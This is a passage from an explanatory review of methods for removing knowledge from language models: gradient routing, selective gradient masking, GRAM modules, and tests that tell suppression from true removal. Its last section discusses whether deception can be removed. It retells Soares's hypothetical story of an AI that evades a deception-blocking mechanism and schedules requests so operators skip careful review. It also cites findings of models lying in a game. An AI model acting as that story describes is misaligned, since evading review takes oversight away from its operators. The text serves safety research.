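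When no labels were missing, the procedure lost its advantage, and filtering resisted fine-tuning best. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage, the procedure resisted fine-tuning about as well as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget set. Combining the procedure with RMU worked better than either alone.

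Cloud and colleagues got less clear results with a model of 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of texts about potentially dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. They then gave the model 32 steps of recovery training on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text, which means the typical probability given to the correct token was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on web text. The gap barely changed when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, which suggests that the neurons held information about more than those words.

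### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, changed two things about the method and called their version selective gradient masking.

The first change was to mask the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation $a_j$ stops the text from changing the weights that produce $a_j$, but the neuron's output vector $v_j$ still changes. Earlier layers also lose the part of the gradient that passes through that neuron. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated every gradient normally and then set the gradients of the protected weights to zero. This protects $v_j$ too and leaves the other updates unchanged, so they could apply it in every layer.

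They also trained the model to manage without the removable part, by switching that part off for some of the wanted text. Each kind of data therefore gets its own treatment:

| Data | Active during the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Removable part |
| Labelled as wanted | General part | General part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

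In a test with known labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They hid the labels of some of the Spanish stories. With 20% hidden, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After ablation, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

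Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny. The method also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues showed new stories, without masks, to a model trained with complete labels and measured the size of the updates each story produced in each set of weights. Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the removable part than English stories did. But the updates to the general weights were similar in size for both languages, so size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish ended up there. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

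A second experiment used real label errors. The goal was to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, which labels whole articles, so an article about a drug may contain a good deal of biology under the label "medicine". The baselines were a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

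| Subject | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters' penalties are negative because the computation saved on biology was used to train on other subjects. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and spared more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as gradient masking and did far less harm to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues reply that, at any given level of performance on the other subjects, gradient masking leaves less biology behind than filtering. They also expect filtering to work less well in frontier models, which may learn a lot from the few documents that a filter misses.

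Shilov and colleagues next fine-tuned the altered models on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted how many tokens of biology each needed to match a model that had never lost that knowledge. The RMU model needed 13 million, and the gradient-masked model needed 92 million, seven times as many. The strict filter also needed 92 million and the weak one 85 million, so the sevenfold difference is evidence that RMU removes knowledge superficially, not that gradient masking works better than filtering. When they started from filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, gradient masking eventually matched the weak filter. The gradient-masked model relearned biology faster at first, which they take as a sign that gradient masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

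In principle, the same training run could also provide a model for trusted users, if the developer left the removable part in place. But the standard version was poor at biology even before ablation, with a compute penalty of 85%. A version with looser masks and a larger removable part had a penalty of 30% before ablation and 88% after.

### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, designed a method for this second use, in which one model serves people with different permissions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

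GRAM adds several small modules to the feed-forward network in every layer, one for each sensitive subject. The original network, called the core, is always on. The layer's output is

$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$ and the switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0. Unlike the experts described earlier, the modules have no router that learns when to use them. During training the label of the data sets the switches, and afterwards the developer does.

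| Batch of text | Active during the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, and sometimes one random module | Everything active |
| A sensitive subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core sometimes |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Everything |

"Core" in the last column includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention heads. "Sometimes" refers to two probabilities. In the largest set of experiments, a random module joined in on 20% of general batches, and the core learned from 50% of the sensitive ones. The core is therefore not fully shielded from virology, and the reasons are easier to see using Roland and colleagues' measure.

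They express each loss as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach that loss. Suppose an ordinary model trained on all the data for 100,000 steps has a virology loss of 2.8 at step 60,000 and 2.5 at the end. Any model with a virology loss of 2.8 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. A developer wants a ratio of about 1 for the subjects to keep and a low one for the subjects to remove. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone. A model that is 60% of the way through training may already predict almost as well as the finished one.

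In a small model, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from sensitive batches. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio on the kept subjects from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised it on the removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89, so they chose values in between. How often general text activates the random modules also requires a compromise. If it never activates a module, switching one on later disturbs the core, and the ratio on general text falls from 0.98 to 0.87. If it always activates one, the core comes to rely on the modules, and the ratio is only 0.79 without them.

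### Children's stories and dual-use subjects

The first full test used two million children's stories with 48 topic labels. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, a module each in a model of 26 million weights. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. One was trained on only the 44 general topics, and the other four were each trained on those 44 plus one of the four topics with modules.

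They also tried two alternatives that take less compute. In the first, they trained a model on general topics, froze it, and trained a separate adapter for each sensitive topic. They used LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds a small, compressed change to each weight matrix. The second, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The table gives average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios for the removed topics after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a few stories about them.

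| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly reproduced the filtered models from a single training run. Fine-tuning reversed almost all of MaxEnt's effect. The removed topics have a high ratio even with filtering, because a model that has never read about aliens can still predict most of the words in a simple story about them. Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 left performance on the general and kept topics roughly constant.

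In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. They put general scientific papers in the core data so that a model without the virology module would still have learned the format of a paper. Otherwise, unfamiliarity with the format might have accounted for part of the apparent loss of virology knowledge.

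GRAM and LoRA performed almost as well as filtering on the general, kept and removed subjects. They also held up about as well when the researchers fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens of each removed subject. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. Filtering needed five times as much training computation because each of the five versions was a separate model. The LoRA result complicates the case for GRAM, since a developer can add adapters to a filtered model without changing how the main training works. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters in a smaller model, the results hardly changed, so the difference between the methods lies in the training rule rather than the shape of the added parts.

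### Sixteen versions from one run

A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off independently, which gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate training run to match each version, and each additional module doubles the number of runs.

This only helps if the modules work together, but GRAM's training never had more than one labelled subject's module active at a time. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four at once, performance on virology was the same as with the virology module alone. With LoRA, adding all four adapters together made the model worse in every category. The researchers don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

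### Half of the labels

Roland and colleagues also trained models of 400 million weights with the labels removed from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the main network trained on the sensitive text in it. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module active, so that absorption could occur. After ablation, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two.

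This is the clearest advantage over filtering in the study, and it agrees with earlier findings by Cloud and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues. But GRAM needed a different design, with modules an eighth of their usual size relative to the ordinary feed-forward network. Roland and colleagues also chose the unlabelled half without regard to content. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that are unusual for their subject, and a module may also absorb these least. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work. The errors in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment were realistic, and the advantage over a weak filter was smaller there.

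### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The scaling experiment covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the amount of training text grew in proportion. Sensitive text was always 1% of the general text. In the version that kept only virology, GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, while larger ones also learn subject-specific facts that they can't pick up from other text.

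Fine-tuning also recovered less in the larger models, but this is partly due to the design of the test. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which is about 22% of the smallest model's training text on a subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes bypassing the protection as relatively harder and more expensive at larger sizes. The experiment supports this only for an attacker whose resources stay fixed as the models grow.

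The larger models still predicted the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did, even though their compute ratios were lower. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with size. A developer worried about whether a model can help to make a pathogen needs a measure of its absolute performance on the removed subjects.

The two largest model sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on virology was well off the trend, which Roland and colleagues attributed to their choice of training settings. They drew a dotted line on the graph to show their guess at the correct value.

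### Removable experts

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its experts at a time, so the experts resemble ready-made modules. In an ordinary model of this type, the router learns how to divide the work among them, but according to earlier research that Roland and colleagues cite, the division doesn't reliably follow subjects. DEMix, a design from 2021, instead assigns one expert in each layer to each subject. Disabling a subject's experts could then approximate a model that had never trained on that subject.

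DEMix did badly in both comparisons with routing. On the 48-topic stories, its compute ratio was 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on kept ones. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which means each expert has to learn basic language separately, even when its topic has little text. On the forest stories, Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the forest expert removed the ability to predict those stories only when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, the deletion improved the model's predictions of forest stories, because the general expert had been trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories. Only one expert per layer was active at a time, so the forest expert could not learn from the unlabelled stories. GRAM can be seen as a corrected version of this design, with a large shared core and small experts that a developer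 controls by hand.

NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), a method that appeared at about the same time as GRAM, also places knowledge in removable weights. It uses sparse masks to isolate many individual facts, whereas GRAM isolates a few broad subjects. Roland and colleagues note that GRAM also limits how much the shared weights learn from the sensitive text, which is meant to separate that knowledge more completely. NULLs would be better suited to requests to delete particular facts, but its developers tested it at only one model size.

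### Obstacles to practical use

All three routing studies judged removal in language models by how well the model predicted text afterwards. None showed that a model without its virology module fails at a practical virology task. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities. Prediction loss usually tracks such abilities, but a dangerous procedure may depend on a few tokens that hardly affect the average loss.

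Nobody has yet established how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Commercial models go through instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests, and this training could strengthen the separation or weaken it. Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The developer also has to choose the subjects before an expensive training run begins, so there is no module to delete for a danger recognised afterwards.

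Some subjects may be too closely related for any method, including filtering, to remove one and keep the other. Roland and colleagues give the example of biology and virology. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who paste the missing information into the prompt. A model that keeps learning after release might also infer the removed knowledge from the related subjects it kept. The relearning tests in these studies don't measure this, because they train the model on the removed subject itself.

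The targets were also nearly all topics, which developers can recognise from the text. The exception is a small reinforcement-learning experiment in which Cloud and colleagues routed two of an agent's behaviours to separate parts of its network. This approach might extend to reward hacking, where a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

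## Checking that a removed function is gone and stays gone

A developer who says that a model has lost an ability has often shown only that the model now does badly on one test. The ability may be gone. But other components may have taken over the work, further training may bring the ability back, or the model may still contain the knowledge without expressing it. Someone judging the claim can ask for five tests, roughly in order of cost:

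1. Test the removed function on new examples, in other wordings and formats.
2. Test the abilities that should have survived, especially the closest neighbours of the removed one.
3. Remove the same number of random components and compare the damage.
4. Fine-tune the altered model and measure how fast the function returns.
5. Give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the function.

### New examples and other wordings

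*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes how researchers recovered facts about Harry Potter from a model that had supposedly forgotten them, partly by changing the format of the questions. Guo, Syed and colleagues found the same problem in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) when they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion weights to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained the models on sentences to complete, and most versions of the edit hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. The exception was a version that trained only certain feed-forward layers, which gave the new answer over 40% more often than the others.

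The evaluator should also ask the original model the new questions. If the original can't answer them in that format, the altered model's failure isn't evidence that the function was removed.

### Self-repair

Later components can repair a function immediately, without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* by ablating whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

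A component's direct effect is the amount that it adds to the logit itself. If no later component reacted, ablating it would lower the logit by that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore use the definition

$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

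When McGrath and colleagues disabled a middle layer of their model, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the leading answer's score. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause.

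Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was partial and erratic. Ablating the same head could worsen the prediction by the head's full contribution on one token, barely change it on another, and occasionally improve it.

They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to a rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the stream so that the rest is multiplied by 1.02. The new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no component acted as a backup.

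An evaluator can recognise self-repair by a drop that is smaller than the component's own contribution and varies widely between examples. The average may hide examples on which the function works as well as ever, so the examples where the altered model still succeeds are worth checking.

These models are now old, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In ordinary use, on nearly every token, a layer partly reverses what the layer before it added, and it reverses less when that layer adds less. Ablating a layer should therefore also reduce the next layer's reversal, which would soften the effect of the ablation, though Patrawala and colleagues didn't try to remove any ability.

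### Neighbouring abilities

General benchmarks can miss damage close to the target. They missed it when Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama began refusing harmless questions about financial advice. Someone who removes the fact that Paris is in France should also test the model's answers about Marseille. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test and found slightly more unintended changes when they trained components other than their chosen feed-forward layers.

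A removal method can badly damage a model's other abilities and still not remove its target thoroughly. Deeb and Roger strengthened one method until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing on four-option questions. Brief retraining still brought back most of the facts the model was supposed to have lost.

The amount of collateral damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared three removal methods across different models, using the same data. With every method, less entangled models lost more of the unwanted knowledge for the same amount of collateral damage. Good results from one model are therefore weak evidence about another.

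### Random removal, and relearning in other neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) show why the random control matters. They fine-tuned small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked all the neurons in each model by how differently they responded to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found, and 1 is perfect.

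| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the ones that supposedly mattered most. For that model, this contradicts Lo and colleagues' view that the drop after targeted deletion confirms they had removed important features. The DistilBERT column looks like a successful removal followed by a rapid return, but their main results include no random control for DistilBERT, so the collapse may partly reflect the loss of half the network.

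After retraining, the function came back in different neurons. In DistilBERT, the share of neurons strongly associated with place names fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% two layers earlier. The neurons that took over the concept tended to have already responded to something similar. One responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before the deletion, and also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining. Because this neuron now served both its old concept and the relearned one, a second deletion would probably damage other functions more than the first did.

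A removed function can return during later training even if the deleted weights stay at zero. An evaluator can detect this by testing for the function again after each round of training. If it has returned, the evaluator needs to redraw the map.

This experiment can't show whether retraining restored what the models had already learned about place names or taught it to them again, because the retraining data contained many labelled place names. DistilGPT2 scored higher after retraining than it had originally, so at least some of its gain was new learning.

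### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it afresh. They split the forget set into facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrained the altered model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model improves on the facts it wasn't retrained on, that knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only made it usable again.

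Their definition of removal is strict. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after the removal, then the information is gone only if

$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after a complete removal would be no different, apart from chance variation in training. Suppression is anything less, where the model stops giving the answer but its weights still depend on it.

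Deeb and Roger tested three methods on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. One was RMU, the scrambling method mentioned earlier, another trained the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%, and scored each method by its recovery rate:

$\text{recovery rate} = \dfrac{\text{accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$

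Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so the methods had mostly suppressed the facts. A model that knows nothing still has a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of about 31%.

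The results were different for random birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. On these, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above the rate for guessing. Many removal studies use such invented facts because researchers don't have to consider where else the model might have learned them, but these facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

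Results from 2026 show that suppression is still common. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the tested methods, including the paper's own K-FADE, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles alone, models altered with two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, regained their original scores on a test of hazardous biology. K-FADE held up better against the Wikipedia articles but not against documents on related subjects. Suppression may still be enough for a company that never releases its weights, because reapplying K-FADE after each round of fine-tuning takes little compute.

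*BLADE* (2026) reports that unlearning with both its new method and a strong rival became less effective after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. This is weaker evidence that the facts were suppressed rather than removed, because the forget set contains the facts being tested, and fine-tuning on it could have taught them again.

### Comparing relearning curves

The speed of relearning is hard to interpret without knowing how long the model would have taken to learn the material from scratch. The ideal reference is a model trained on the same data minus the forget set, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this standard. Fine-tuning such a model on harmless data should not make it produce the forgotten content, but an altered model often does produce it after the same fine-tuning.

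In this invented example, a developer has removed a subject from two copies of a model that originally scored 80% on four-option questions about it. An evaluator fine-tunes both copies and a reference model that was never trained on the subject, using new texts about it.

| Steps of fine-tuning | Model A | Model B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 50 | 78% | 27% | 27% |
| 500 | 80% | 41% | 40% |
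| 5,000 | 80% | 78% | 77% |

A and B do equally badly on the subject before fine-tuning, but A recovers almost fully within 50 steps. The reference barely improves over the same steps, so A can't have learned the subject from the texts that quickly. Most of A's knowledge must have survived the removal.

B recovers no faster than the reference, so this test gives no sign that any knowledge survived. That conclusion depends on comparing B with the reference. If the reference had needed 50,000 steps, B's recovery in 5,000 would be evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed. Even if B's knowledge is gone, anyone with the weights, the texts and enough computing power can put it back, just as they could teach it to the reference.

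Suppose a second evaluator now raises the learning rate tenfold. B reaches 78% in 100 steps, while the reference reaches only 30%. B had kept the knowledge, and the first recipe was simply bad at recovering it. A failure to recover under one recipe is therefore not proof of absence, for several reasons:

- The settings may be wrong. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates on every model. For RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they searched a much wider range of settings, and then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.
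- The test may stop too early. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes on 50 forget documents at a single learning rate, for at most 500 steps. It uses the results only to rank methods under that budget, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.
- The method may have suppressed each fact separately. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on some facts might then fail to release the others, even though all of them are still in the weights.

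An evaluator should first test a retraining recipe on a model that is known to still contain the knowledge it was trained to suppress. Deeb and Roger trained the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and retraining on other suppressed birthdays raised it to 83%. If a recipe can't recover the knowledge in a model like this, its failure on another model isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

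Two altered models should also start from the same score when their recovery is compared. If one falls from 80% to 30%, another falls from 80% to 50%, and both return to 60%, the second has regained fewer points even though both end at the same score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where their accuracy on the forget set is nearly identical.

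A reference model trained without the forget set is often unavailable, because training a large model again takes too much compute. The studies of routed models had one only because their models were small enough to train again on filtered data. A check that needs less compute is to run the retraining on a model that was never trained on a set of invented facts. Deeb and Roger did this with their set of invented birthdays. The best score after retraining was 31.2%, close to guessing, which confirmed that learning some of the birthdays hardly helps with the rest.

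The split into independent facts doesn't work for skills, because a model that practises half of a set of programming exercises will get better at the other half whether or not it could program before. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, so an evaluator has to rely on the comparison with a reference for these.

### Does knowing where a fact is help to remove it?

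*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a map of where a model stores a fact may not make removing that fact more reliable. The paper studied causal tracing, a form of denoising. This method scrambles the word "Paris" in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer answers "France". It then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the probability of "France" returns.

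They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights. They also used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix, to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by

$\dfrac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

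Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict which layers were best to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly worse when the traces were stronger (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more editing methods and four more goals, one of which was to erase a fact without replacing it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers can supply a fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another provides. If so, the best place to change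 an answer may not be where the model normally keeps it.

Guo and colleagues replied that the outcome depends on the kind of localisation. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods, which select components by their effect on the output, favour components that turn a known fact into an answer and miss those that look the fact up. To find the lookup components for athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. Edits to these layers were the ones that carried over to multiple-choice questions.

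They also used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining each edited model on half of the athletes' true sports and testing it on the other half. The models regained about 20% of the lost accuracy after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. After the causal-tracing edits, a classifier could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, which is direct evidence of suppression. Training random feed-forward layers, or all of them, did not work as well as training the lookup layers.

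The evidence is narrow, partly because the relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the facts were no longer independent, because a model that relearns half of the players can guess the rest. On a broader set of facts, the models relearned nothing after any version of the edit, so the test couldn't distinguish good localisation from bad. The researchers also chose the lookup layers by hand, using facts with short, known answers, which are easier to trace than a broad ability such as persuasion.

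The two findings are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether a new answer replaced the old one in the same kind of sentence, and edits in many places can do that. The advantage that Guo and colleagues found appeared when they changed the format or retrained the model, which are the tests that matter for claiming that a function is gone.

*LACUNA* (2026) cites research from 2025 that supports Hase and colleagues, finding that targeting the weights that localisation methods select is not what makes unlearning succeed. It also explains that the dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary trained model hold a given fact, and comparing localisation methods only shows whether they agree. LACUNA is a testbed that avoids this problem by fixing where the knowledge will go before the model is trained on the data. Researchers can then tell whether a failed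 removal targeted the wrong weights or targeted the right ones and still left the knowledge behind.

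## Whether deception or goal-seeking can be removed as a part

Most of the removals described so far targeted a subject, such as virology, or a kind of output, such as harmful answers. Ngo's original targets, deception and goal-directed agency, are traits that can appear in work on any subject.

### Why a trait is harder to map

A developer who wants to remove virology from a model can use virology papers as the forget set, but no comparable collection exists for deception, because the same sentence, such as "The server is down", can be true, an honest mistake or a lie. A forget set of false sentences would mix lies with errors and fiction, and it would leave out true statements chosen to mislead.

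Deception also uses abilities that people want to keep. To deceive someone, a model has to represent what that person believes and predict how they will react. A good tutor uses the same abilities to work out why a pupil keeps making a mistake. Goal-seeking is even harder to isolate, because an agent pursues a goal even when it books a trip or fixes a bug. The examples of goal-seeking to remove (the forget set) would overlap with most of the examples of behavior to keep (the retain set).

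A test may also capture only one form of the trait. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) put 38 models in a game where lying about their faction helped them win, and all of them lied. In some open models, it also examined sparse autoencoder features that automatic labelling had linked to deception. These features seldom activated during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying, so an engineer who relied on the labels would have removed the wrong features.

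Some evidence suggests that different lies share an internal signature. *Rift* (2026) let two small models invent their own lies about facts they knew. A summary measure of their activations, called residual rank, was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer about the same fact. Telling the models to hide the deception did not make it harder to detect. But the sample is small, because one model lied about only 24 of the 35 facts and the other about only 11. The signature can be used to detect lies, but it doesn't identify components that an engineer could delete.

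### Soares's argument that there may be no part to remove

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that deception can arise from reasoning that is useful for other purposes. He was responding to researchers who thought that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive. His illustration is a story about an advanced AI:

1. The AI sends experiments to a biology lab run by people. Its training has produced a mechanism that recognises thoughts leading towards deception and shuts them down.
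2. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The real cause is that the operators are reviewing them, but the mechanism blocks that thought. From the pattern alone, the AI estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next message will lock up the lab for 200 years.
3. It tries to work out which instructions cause delays. The answer depends on the operators, so the mechanism keeps interrupting.
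4. A process that monitors the AI's reasoning treats the interruptions as an ordinary fault. It restates the problem as an abstract graph, a format that has helped with strategy games and network routing. The operators become nodes, and their tendency to check the AI's work becomes a set of numbers on the edges.
5. A search of the graph finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen small requests first and then wait for a particular weekday. This plan avoids careful review. The mechanism doesn't react, because it never learned to recognise deception in a graph.
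6. The AI translates the solution back and finds that it makes sense. It then discovers that there are topics it can't think about normally, and starts trying to fix that.

No single step in the AI's reasoning is deceptive, and each uses a method that had worked on harmless problems. Soares concludes that the deception comes from a fact about the world, which is that deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its goals. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too. Developers could train the AI not to restate problems in new forms, but that would cripple its reasoning.

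Soares's reasoning about training also applies to ablation. Suppose an engineer deleted every component that was active when the AI thought about fooling its operators. The AI could still restate the problem as a graph and search it, using components that a functional map would label as planning or routing.

Soares saw two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not actually help it achieve, or they could ensure that an AI never combines its methods of thought in a way that takes advantage of deception being useful. He thought the second required a deep understanding of how the AI thinks, which is far more than a rough map provides.

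He called the story fanciful and didn't expect a real AI to fail in exactly this way. He claimed that any set of methods powerful enough for the job could combine in some unwanted way. He also warned that early success in making an AI honest would be weak evidence that a more capable one could be made honest. The argument is therefore hard to test on current models, since a successful removal today would not refute it.

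A later response, *thoughts on solving deep deception*, supports Soares's view of where deception comes from. In its example, organisms under selection to replicate came to mislead the person overseeing them. It describes the deception as a property of the environment and the overseer more than of the organisms. The overseer solved the problem by watching for the specific outcome he didn't want and stopping it as it began.

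### Replies to Soares

Byrnes argued in the comments that the AI in the story was bound to fail, because it wanted to finish its task but had only a reflex against deception. An AI that also wanted to be honest would use its intelligence for both aims. It might search its own plans for anything resembling deception and count finding it as a success.

He gave a simple formula to show that an agent can hold on to two competing desires. If $A$ is how far it achieves the task and $B$ is how honest it is, its goal could be to maximise

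$U = \log A + \log B$

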